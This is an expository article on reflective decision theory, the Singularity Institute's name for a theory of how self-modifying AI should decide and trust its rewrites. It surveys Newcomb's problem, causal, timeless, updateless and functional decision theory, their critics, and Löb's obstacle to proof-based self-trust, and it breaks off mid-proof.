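# Reflective decision theory: the Singularity Institute's early name for the decision theory of self-modifying AI

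## What the Singularity Institute meant by the name

Reflective decision theory was the Singularity Institute's name for a theory it wanted but did not have, which would explain how an agent should decide when it can rewrite its own decision procedure. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) began in 2000 as a nonprofit working on advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to build Friendly AI, meaning a self-improving AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes itself. Decision theory became part of the project because of the requirement that the goals stay good.

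Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The textbook answer is to maximise expected utility. For each action *a*, take every possible outcome *o*, multiply its value to the agent by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P stands for the agent's beliefs and U for its goals. The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

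The formula leaves out the code that applies it. The agent's code stores P and U, does the adding, and picks the action with the highest total. A theorist can usually ignore this code because nothing the agent does will alter it. That is no longer true under self-modification, which means that an agent changes its own source code or builds a successor to take its place. The agent's available actions then include replacing P, U, or the formula.

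### How the institute and Yudkowsky put the aim

The Singularity Institute's official statement of the aim was a short passage in *Research Areas* (2011), a web page whose text survives in a copy that a blogger posted on 7 April of that year. The latest dated work on the page is from 2006, so the wording may be some years older than the copy. The institute sorted its plans into eight areas and put "Reflective Decision Theory" in the first, the mathematical theory of general intelligence. It argued that statistical decision theory, as it stood, had little to teach about software that regularly decides to change its own source code in radical ways. Until someone fixed this, the institute held, nobody could formally understand self-modifying systems, the dangers they might pose, or how to keep them safe over the long term.

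The next item on the list was the dynamics of goals under self-modification, including the conditions under which an AI's goals stay the same as it rewrites itself. The Singularity Institute judged that making "keep your goals the same" a top-level goal was clearly insufficient. That seems right, since a programmer may want code without bugs and still write bugs. Further conditions were necessary, and the institute believed nobody had seriously investigated them.

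A later item on the same page was about programs that use probabilistic reasoning to model their own behaviour and alter themselves accordingly. Two proprietary designs, Novamente and Self-Aware Systems, already used parts of this idea, though no general theory covered it. The institute therefore did not see self-modification as a purely distant prospect.

On his website, Yudkowsky described his research programme as developing a formal theory of how a mind would modify itself precisely, "including modifications to the part of itself that does the modifying". He presented this work in the context of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term for a feedback loop in which a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself to become smarter, and so becomes better at rewriting itself. If that happens, the goals of the first mind able to do it may determine much of what happens afterwards.

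Yudkowsky also argued that such a mind would tend to keep its goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he can foresee the killings and does not now want them. This is a good reason to think that an AI would want to preserve its goals, but the institute had already granted that wanting to is not enough. Gandhi also knows what the pill does, while an AI may not know what a million lines of new code would do.

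The label remained in use in at least one place after the institute changed its name. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography on Edge, a website for scientists and other intellectuals, describes him as concerned with "a reflective decision theory" as a foundation for describing agents whose preferences stay stable while they rewrite their source code. The biography mentions MIRI, the name the institute adopted in 2013, so its present wording dates from that year or later.

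### An AI that considers rewriting its own induction

Yudkowsky worked through the idea most concretely in a July 2008 essay, *My Kind of Reflection*. Philosophers have long worried about induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. The evidence that induction works is that it has worked before, which is itself an inductive argument. Yudkowsky treated this as an engineering problem. He imagined an inductive AI considering whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction, and asked what the AI should do.

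Suppose an AI forecasts each morning whether the day will be sunny, and all 98 days it has seen were sunny. It uses a rule due to Laplace: after *n* sunny days out of *n*, the probability that the next is sunny is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), here 99/100. It values a correct forecast at 1 and a wrong one at 0. Someone proposes a rewrite that reverses the rule, so that the program predicts cloud after a long run of sun. The AI evaluates the proposal using its current code and beliefs. It calculates that the new code would forecast cloud tomorrow and be right with probability 0.01, while the old code would forecast sun and be right with probability 0.99, so it rejects the rewrite. The same calculation can favour a rewrite that produces the same forecasts in half the time, or one that makes them more accurate by reading a barometer.

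In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with the AI using induction to judge induction. He cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that a calculation should use all the available information. An agent that thinks induction works therefore has no reason to set it aside when evaluating induction itself. He also distinguished whether induction works from why it works. The first question is about what probability to assign to the next round, and an inductive AI may answer it inductively. The second is about why the universe is regular, which "because induction works" does not explain.

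This rested on a principle that Yudkowsky called naturalistic: the AI should treat the transistors inside it just like transistors anywhere else. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, does not do this. It combines probabilistic prediction with expected utility, but it places the agent outside the world that the agent predicts. The definition does not represent the fact that an anvil dropped on the agent's hardware would end its calculations. Such an agent also cannot properly consider a change to its own code, because it has no beliefs about that code.

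A decision rule is usually called *reflectively consistent* if an agent using it, free to choose its own rule, would approve keeping it. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky argued that this consistency is a side effect of the AI's attempt to get the highest expected utility from its source code, and he declined to make it the goal. He compared consistency to agreement among maps. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other, but so will one imaginary map and four copies of it.

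The weather forecaster example supports his point. An AI that had used the upside-down rule from the start would, after 98 sunny days, give cloud a probability of 0.99. If it considered switching to ordinary induction, it would calculate that ordinary induction would forecast sun and almost certainly be wrong, so it would keep its rule. It would be reflectively consistent, even though it had been wrong every day since the first sunny one. Consistency can therefore rule out decision rules that would lead an AI to replace them, but it can't identify which of the remaining rules are good.

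Yudkowsky held that going round a loop of justification through the meta-level differs from ordinary circular argument, but admitted that he had not formalised the difference. He described his reflective theory as "something I'm trying to work out, not something I have in hand".

### Two problems under one label

The forecaster's case is easy because tomorrow's weather does not depend on which rule the AI runs, and because the AI can work out exactly what the new code would do. In real cases, either condition may fail, and each failure causes a different problem.

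In the first case, the environment responds to the decision rule itself. Other agents may read the AI's source code, or predict its choices well enough to reward or punish it in advance for the kind of agent it is. A rule that seems sensible for each individual action can then do badly overall, and an agent using it may conclude that it would do better with a different one. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an agent faces a very reliable predictor. The task here is to find a rule the agent would have no reason to replace, which Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* tried to do for Newcomb's problem.

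Now suppose that the environment is as indifferent as the weather but the new code is cleverer than the old. The expected utility formula still applies. For a proposed program *q* it reads

EU(install *q*) = Σ P(*o* | *q* runs) × U(*o*)

where P and U are those of the present program. The difficulty is how to fill in P(*o* | *q* runs). The present program cannot list everything that *q* will do, since if it could it would already be as capable as *q*. And *q* will go on to consider rewrites of its own. The present program has to trust *q*'s reasoning in general, including *q*'s reasoning about whom to trust next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ran into Löb's theorem here, a result in logic that makes such trust surprisingly hard to justify by proof.

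The institute's short description fits the problem of trust at least as well as the problem of the rule. Other people used the name mainly for the rule. *Reflective Decision Theory*, an entry on the community site LessWrong, connects the name to Newcomb's problem and gives timeless decision theory as a proposed solution. Progress on one problem need not bring progress on the other, though they are easy to confuse because a full account of self-modifying agents would need to solve both. An agent might have an excellent rule but no grounds for trusting its successor to apply it, or it might be able to verify that its successor will follow a bad rule.

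### What a finished theory was for

Yudkowsky had high hopes for the theory. In October 2009 he said that anyone with the complete decision process could run it as an AI, and that he would already be writing the code if he had it. In 2011 he told the mathematician John Baez that he planned to finish a book on rationality, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and then devote himself to the decision theory of self-modifying systems. He would then implement the theory and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win".

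One reader of the interview asked whether reflective decision theory was all that superhuman intelligence required. The answer was that one would also need a way to compute it approximately and efficiently in realistic situations. This is a large additional requirement. The expected utility formula has been around for a long time, but nobody can run it as an AI because it does not specify how a machine can find good actions with limited time and memory.

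The more plausible part of the hope concerned safety. Yudkowsky told Baez that a young AI could recover from most of its mistakes. If it was wrong about the outside world, it could revise its beliefs and keep its goals. But if it accidentally changed its utility function while rewriting its own code, it would no longer want to change it back. It might rewrite its code millions or billions of times, so even a tiny error rate would be too high.

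Yudkowsky proposed mathematical proof as the remedy. Chip manufacturers sometimes prove that a design is correct before they build it. Human engineers suggest the intermediate steps, automated provers fill them in, and a simple program checks the result. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed AI could combine these abilities and verify all of its code this way. He limited this claim to proofs about the AI's own thought processes, for instance that the new code still weighed probabilities correctly and served the same utility function, provided that the transistors worked as specified. The AI could not prove that its actions would turn out well, because it would have no certain knowledge of the outside world. Reflective decision theory would have to specify what the AI should prove before it accepts a change.

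Yudkowsky also thought that the theory could be dangerous. He once wrote that a constructive theory of "reflective decision systems" would amount to a theory of how to build a self-improving AI, and would be useful to destructive projects sooner than to good ones. He called it "a weapon of math destruction". One LessWrong reader objected that AIXI and similar ideals had been public for years without doing much to help anyone build real systems, and wondered why Yudkowsky had then written up timeless decision theory for the public. Another reader suggested that by "reflective decision systems" he had meant a theory specifically of agents that modify themselves. If so, Yudkowsky treated the two problems as separate and worried mostly about publishing a solution to the problem of trust.

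A LessWrong comment on the decision theory post *What Program Are You* also warned against wanting the whole theory at once. It introduced the phrase "Complete Theory Bias" for the desire to settle every open question. The commenter thought this desire ruined work on large, confusing problems because it kept people from stating clearly which part they were trying to solve. The later history of reflective decision theory suggests that the warning was sound.

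### Objections

Reflective decision theory would not settle the most important question, which is what goal an AI should have. Even if an AI can provably keep its utility function through every rewrite, someone still has to give it the right one, and perfectly preserving a bad goal would be worse than useless. Some readers raised this objection, but the Singularity Institute had already recognised the problem. It listed the formalisation of Friendly AI as a separate task, along with that of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal to derive an AI's top-level goal from the collective desires of a population.

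In the LessWrong discussion *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, one participant separated the tasks less clearly, treating reflective decision theory as the tool that would extrapolate a person's values. Given the person's actual values, the theory would work out what those values would become if changed according to their own implicit ideals. The participant added that no such theory yet existed, and that there might be several, in which case the choice among them should depend on how the person's mind works. On this reading, the theory affects which goals the AI ends up with, but this is one participant's interpretation, and nothing in the institute's own entry supports it.

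In the discussion of *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, Yudkowsky wrote that a reflective decision theory was at the top of his theoretical to-do list. A reader replied that this sounded like general AI research, and that a plan for Friendly AI is only as strong as its weakest link. Another commenter proposed first learning from decision theory what information defines a decision problem, then learning how to extract that information from human beings, and only then looking for an efficient algorithm that goes on solving the human problem. The reader granted that this might work if each step was feasible in time, but doubted the steps after the first and added that almost any basic research could end up helping. Solid-state physics, for example, might yield cheap technology, which might calm political unrest, which might make armies more careful with AI. This objection seems to deserve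 a better answer than it got, because the proposed plan shows how decision theory could matter but gives little reason to think that the later steps can be carried out.

Another participant argued that people who merely want useful machines can do without the theory. In the participant's view, existing decision theory was good enough to automate 99% of jobs if someone knew how to implement it, so such a project would work on the implementation. This was compatible with the institute's case for the research. The participant had in mind a builder with no special interest in proofs about self-improving systems, while the institute's case rested on systems that rewrite themselves and on the damage a single uncorrected change of goals could do. But the participant's argument does show that commercial developers would have little incentive to wait for the theory.

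One objection in *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* was that the problem might disappear if an AI were described as a device that observes nothing, outputs a program to run next, and stops. On this view, the AI takes only one action and never modifies itself, so its designers need no theory of self-modification. They need only make sure that it picks the best program according to its goals, and stable goals then follow almost automatically. One reply, which sided with the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov, was that the proposal avoided the issue by leaving it to the AI, without describing an algorithm known to deal with it. The reply seems decisive, because to choose a good program the device must predict what a program possibly much smarter than itself will do over a long future, which is the problem of trust again. The redescription is still useful because it shows that the problem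 arises whenever one reasoner hands over to another, even if no agent literally edits its own files.

### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, of the University of Konstanz, independently developed a similarly named "reflexive decision theory". He presented a first version in April 2003 and published the theory in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012). His agents reflect on their decisions but do not rewrite any code. Spohn treats a decision, a complex of beliefs, desires and intention, as a cause distinct from the act that follows. His best example is the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink, at noon tomorrow, a toxin that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money does not depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you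 cannot honestly intend to. Spohn replied that a firm decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so it is rational to decide to drink and then do so without reconsidering. He claimed to reach this result within causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action that causes the best expected results, and he treated Newcomb's problem in the same way. But an agent may first hear of Newcomb's problem after the prediction, so Spohn had to suppose that a rational agent was committed all along without ever having thought about it, which he conceded may be the weak part of his account.

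## Finding a decision rule that an agent would keep

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a Predictor sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The Predictor has since gone away, and nothing you do now can change what the boxes hold.

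Suppose the Predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever kind of player it faces. People who take one box get the million whenever it is right, so they average 1,000,000*p* dollars. People who take both always get $1,000, and they also get the million whenever it is wrong, so they average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). The two averages are equal when

1,000,000*p* = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.5005.

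One-boxers therefore end up richer on average even if the Predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. At *p* = 0.99, they average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxers.

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes anyway. Let *q* be its probability that box B is full. Its choice cannot cause the box to fill or empty, so it uses the same *q* for both options. Box B alone is then worth 1,000,000*q*, and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

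An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it chooses badly in some other problems. In Yudkowsky's example, you take part in a drug trial and drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious taste for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who then eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. An EDT agent eats chocolate, because its expected payoff is $900,000 given that choice and only $101,000 given vanilla. Before the trial, though, it would have preferred to commit to vanilla, because the soda was still a coin toss and the expected payoff was $501,000 with vanilla and $500,000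 with chocolate.

### The causal agent that rewrites itself

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a highly reliable Predictor will read its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes from Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. Rewriting its code on Monday to take one box would cause the Predictor to find a one-boxing program. The agent calculates that keeping its code leads to about $1,000 and rewriting it to about $1,000,000, so it rewrites. CDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent in this case. The argument uses only the agent's own causal reasoning and doesn't assume that one-boxing is rational. Yudkowsky allowed one trivial exception, which is that an agent would keep CDT if it valued reasoning causally more than any sum of money.

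The rewritten agent still takes both boxes in some cases. Suppose it makes the change at 7 p.m. and later meets a Predictor that read its code at 6 p.m. At 7 p.m. the agent reasoned that no new code could cause that Predictor to have filled box B, so it wrote in an exception to take both boxes whenever the prediction predates the rewrite. A good enough Predictor will have foreseen this at 6 p.m. and left box B empty.

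*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a MIRI paper, discusses a related case. Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If a programmer can alter one copy after the copying, CDT correctly favours making that copy defect, because the change affects only that copy. But if a copy rewrites itself on the same reasoning, its twin will do so too, and both will defect.

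The patched agent, which LessWrong contributors call "Son-of-CDT", seems to have no reason to change again. At 8 p.m. it would still calculate that dropping the exception costs $1,000 and gains nothing. So it may well be reflectively consistent, like the upside-down weather forecaster, and still miss out on a million dollars with every early Predictor.

### Which losses count against a rule

Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Some problems do, such as one Yudkowsky imagined in which a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering consequences. An agent that maximises expected utility would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically on that occasion, but this is not a criticism of maximising expected utility.

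He therefore distinguished problems by what their outcomes depend on. In an *action-determined* problem, the outcome depends on the agent only through actions it has already taken. In a *decision-determined* problem, the outcome may also depend on what sort of choice the agent makes, including future choices, but on nothing else about the agent. The alphabetical problem is neither, because the superintelligence inspects the agent's method of choosing. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, because the Predictor treats all one-boxers alike, however they reached their choice. Yudkowsky held that CDT is reflectively consistent on action-determined problems, and that a better rule should be reflectively consistent on the larger class of decision-determined problems.

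The philosopher James Joyce had already considered the complaint that causal agents end up poor. In his version of the problem, people whom a psychologist expects to refuse an offer of $1,000 have $1,000,000 in their accounts. His causal reasoner, Rachel, takes the $1,000 but admits she would like to be the type who refuses. Joyce argued that she is wishing for better options, and that she is right to take the money given the options she has. I think the two sides are answering different questions. Joyce's defence may be right about what Rachel should do once she has the offer, but it gives a programmer no reason to write an AI that reasons like her.

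### Timeless decision theory, step by step

Yudkowsky listed the main ideas of timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009. He started from causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl used to analyse cause and effect. Each node in these diagrams stands for a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if a variable had some value, one cuts the arrows leading into its node, sets the value directly, and follows the arrows leading out. Pearl's followers call this an intervention, or surgery.

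Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to compute 123 × 456, and you know the full physical state of each but haven't done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once you know everything that went into the two calculators, learning what one displays should give you no information about the other. Yet if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator does too, because you hadn't known the product and now you do. Uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that one has not carried out is called logical uncertainty.

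Yudkowsky's remedy was to add a node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with arrows to both displays. The node behaves much like an ordinary cause. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third, slightly faulty one showed 56,086, you would treat the displays as evidence about the node's value and favour 56,088.

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, and a good Predictor has in effect run the same computation or something that tracks it. So the TDT agent draws a node for the output of its own decision computation, with one arrow to its action and another to the Predictor's forecast. It intervenes on that node, where a CDT agent would intervene on the physical action alone. The rule is to choose

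argmax over *A* in Actions of Σ Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over every *O* in Outcomes. Actions, outcomes and utilities are as in the ordinary expected utility formula, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest total. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", worked out by surgery on the graph. The bar means "given", and "rest of universe" covers what the agent knows about everything else. P is the probability that the graph then assigns. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to itself, by a technique borrowed from the logician Kurt Gödel. It does not go round forever, because the surgery assumes an output and never has to run the computation again to find it.

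In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" changes both the action and the forecast, so the average winnings are 1,000,000*p*. Setting it to "two boxes" gives 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). These averages are the same as before, and the agent takes one box for any *p* above 0.5005. In the soda trial, no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the soda, so the agent eats vanilla.

The weak point is how to draw the graph. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he did not yet have a general method for cases where computations depend on each other, or where one computation reasons about another without simulating it. The philosophers' puzzles come with the arrows already specified, but a real AI would have to work out where they go.

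He claimed only that TDT's behaviour corresponds to reflective consistency on problems where your payoff depends on the type of decision you make and not otherwise on the algorithm that produced it.

### Wei Dai's counterexample

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for his work in cryptography, replied with a case in which TDT seemed to fail even this test. Omega, the site's usual name for an all-powerful predictor, has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You submit a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. The payoffs, yours first, are:

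| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| You defect | 6 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect. Each of Omega's two TDT programs, if picked, is equally likely to face your program or the other TDT program, which will make the same choice it does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. Defecting has a payoff of 1, since both possible opponents would then defect. So Omega's programs cooperate, and your program defects and earns 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and yours earns 5.

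You should therefore submit CDT, even if you run TDT yourself. Dai added that if you had to play in person and the stakes were high enough, you would rewrite yourself from TDT into something that defects. Omega's AIs cannot do the same, because they cannot modify themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that the game lies outside the class he had specified. Omega's AIs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so two algorithms that both defect can face different payoffs. He also asked why the TDT programs should tolerate this. They might defect against anyone who submits CDT, which would remove the incentive to submit it. Whether they can do this depends on who commits first, which he considered an open problem. He also argued that a TDT agent with a reason to become a CDT agent should simply defect instead of rewriting itself. Dai replied that the rewrite matters because the opponents read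 the source code, and they can't distinguish a rewritten agent from one that had always used CDT.

Under the first answer, the claim holds as Yudkowsky worded it. But it is narrow, because it does not cover programs that read each other's code, which are among the main reasons for wanting a new decision theory for AI.

Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, which considers 99 agents using "logical decision theory" (LDT), a general name for TDT and its relatives, and one CDT agent. He pointed out that an agent with a slightly different algorithm, LDT-Prime, could also defect against the 99 without its choice being correlated with theirs, and would still do well on Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent's win is therefore not a point in favour of CDT itself. This is a fair defence of LDT against CDT, but it does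 little to show that LDT is reflectively consistent, because LDT-Prime is another algorithm that an LDT agent might wish it had.

Yudkowsky also argued that the tournament is unfair. In his example, an agent finds a $20 bill, and Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick it up. A CDT agent takes the bill and thinks the LDT agent foolish for leaving it, but the LDT agent sees that taking the bill has a terrible consequence only in its own case. Yudkowsky nevertheless conceded that such cases technically refute the general statement that LDT agents do well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT agents, and that the tournament seems fairly natural.

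### What UDT and FDT changed

Shortly before the counterexample, Dai had proposed his own theory, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and observations, and must return an output. It regards the world as a larger program that calls S in various places, and it picks the output that makes the larger program run best. The main difference from TDT is that the agent never uses X to rule out possible worlds and then disregard them.

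The difference shows up in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it refuses, because paying can then only lose it money. Dai wrote the game as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays on heads ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. Even if Omega's predictions are imperfect, paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

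Before the toss, any agent that expected the game would want to be one that pays, so an agent that would update on the result and refuse has a reason to rewrite itself, while a UDT agent does not. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses its whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. This lets two copies coordinate when they receive different inputs and win only by giving different answers, which is hard if each considers its own input separately.

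Dai left two large gaps. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition" would supply probabilities for facts the agent could not prove, and that someone could translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

Functional decision theory (FDT) came later and was aimed at philosophers. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and their agent chooses the output that would have the best results. They call the link between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*. If one calculator shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so will any other that works. A Predictor with an accurate model of you is linked to you in the same way, but a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is not, since it contains no model of your choice. So an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem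 but smokes if it enjoys smoking, where an EDT agent would abstain to avoid the bad news.

Most of FDT was already in TDT. FDT added a simpler statement of the theory, a comparison with the philosophical literature, and a broader claim of success. FDT agents also behave like UDT agents in cases where TDT's updating causes problems. For example, if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and an FDT agent sees the million, it still leaves the $1,000.

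### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his simplest case, you can escape ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thought this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is no longer an option.

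How often FDT leads to this result depends on the stakes and the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability *e*. Refusers lose 1,000,000*e* dollars on average, and payers lose slightly under $1. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million, so an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. The objection still applies to a nearly perfect blackmailer, though such a blackmailer would misjudge hardly any refusers.

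One reader, artifax, argued that the situations in which FDT agents do badly are logically impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with an imperfect one, and that FDT agents do better overall. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this was the right test. He preferred to compare agents across decision problems regardless of how those problems arose, and admitted he could not prove that his test was better. The LessWrong user dxu, also defending FDT, suggested that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing helps determine whether they are real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

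In a second case, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells you to have children, and Schwarz concluded that FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. Artifax objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz didn't think that helped, because he had not assumed that the father's choice was certain to match yours.

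His technical objection seems the most serious. To evaluate an option, an FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the function really returns "one box", then supposing it returns "two boxes" lets you derive both that box B is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged the problem as open, and none of the defences above solves it.

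Schwarz also questioned whether an engineer needs FDT at all. One could build a CDT agent that cares about others, or one too proud to give in to blackmail, and it would do well in most situations that matter. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thought such problems practically never arise. It is less clear that they are so rare for software. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. The AI gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only it defects and 0 if only it cooperates, so it averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

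### No rule is safe from every problem

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct, for any decision rule, a problem in which agents who follow the rule get less money than agents who violate it. Call the rule XDT. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 if not. If XDT requires taking the transparent box, agents who follow it get $1,000 and those who take the opaque box get $2,000. If XDT requires taking the opaque box, agents who follow it get nothing and those who take the transparent box get $1,000.

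Nobody has to predict the player or check which rule the player uses, so the problem is hard to dismiss as one that simply penalizes agents for using XDT. Skalse considered the reply that followers of XDT face a different problem from everyone else, because knowing their own rule tells them what is in the box. He thought this reply might work, but noted that it would also disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem. An XDT agent that expected this problem would earn $1,000 more by modifying itself beforehand to make the opposite choice. No rule can therefore be reflectively consistent on every problem, and any claim of consistency has to be limited to a specified class of problems.

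For UDT, one fairly clear example of such a class is games in which all players have the same utility function. *udt as a nash equilibrium* observes that in these games, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching alone, and that it gives them all the highest expected utility possible. The prisoner's dilemma falls outside this class because the players want different things. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that UDT agents in that game have little basis for working out which equilibrium they are in, or for trusting each other to play it.

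In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. It had seemed to solve several problems at once, he wrote, but it had replaced one big open question with many. His own counterexample was still unresolved, as were "commitment races", in which agents rush to bind themselves before their rivals do, and the old question of how to reason about what would follow if a computation had a different output.

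Another problem was that indexical values, which refer to the agent itself, are not reflectively consistent. Suppose you care about your own comfort and expect a machine to copy you tonight. Today you may want both copies to share fairly, but tomorrow each will favour itself, so you have a reason to change what they will want. UDT avoids this problem by assuming that agents have no indexical values, although humans seem to have them.

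One respondent argued that Dai was asking too much of a decision theory, and gave the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Any sensible agent swerves for a rock, but two copies of an ideal agent would have to treat each other symmetrically, so a rock does better against an ideal agent than the agent's own copy does. Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory. He was troubled that a CDT agent in his game does not want to become more like a UDT agent, apparently for good reason, which made it hard to say on what basis UDT was an advance.

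## Trusting a rewritten version of oneself

An agent with an excellent decision rule still has to judge whether a new program, perhaps a cleverer one, will serve its goals. The obvious design is an agent that accepts a rewrite only if it can prove the rewrite is good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the forerunner of this design, the Gödel machine. A Gödel machine runs an initial program, which need not be very good, while searching for a proof that replacing its code would yield more utility than keeping it. When it finds such a proof, it makes the replacement. Keeping the code leaves open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so even the first rewrite it accepts must be better than continuing to search.

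*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simpler, related design. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action, which may be a rewrite of the agent. The suggester must attach a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes the default. The agent can use a highly capable but unreliable suggester because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

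Yudkowsky wanted proofs rather than tests because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If testing leaves a one-in-a-million chance that each rewrite corrupts the goals, the chance of at least one corruption in a million rewrites is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Proofs avoid this accumulation, as he explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced his paper with Herreshoff. They are as reliable as their axioms, so if the axioms are true, the millionth proof adds no new risk.

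### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Yudkowsky spent much of his talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, on a difficulty with this design. *AI reflection problem*, a LessWrong post about the talk, describes the task as building an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and rewrite itself on that basis, without losing any of its ability to rewrite itself further. A commenter on the post called the missing theory "reflective decision theory".

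The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Anyone who trusts T believes □P → P for every statement P, but T can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P itself.

To prove this, suppose T proves □P → P. Gödel's self-reference technique gives us a sentence S that T proves is equivalent to □S → P, which means "if S is provable, then P".

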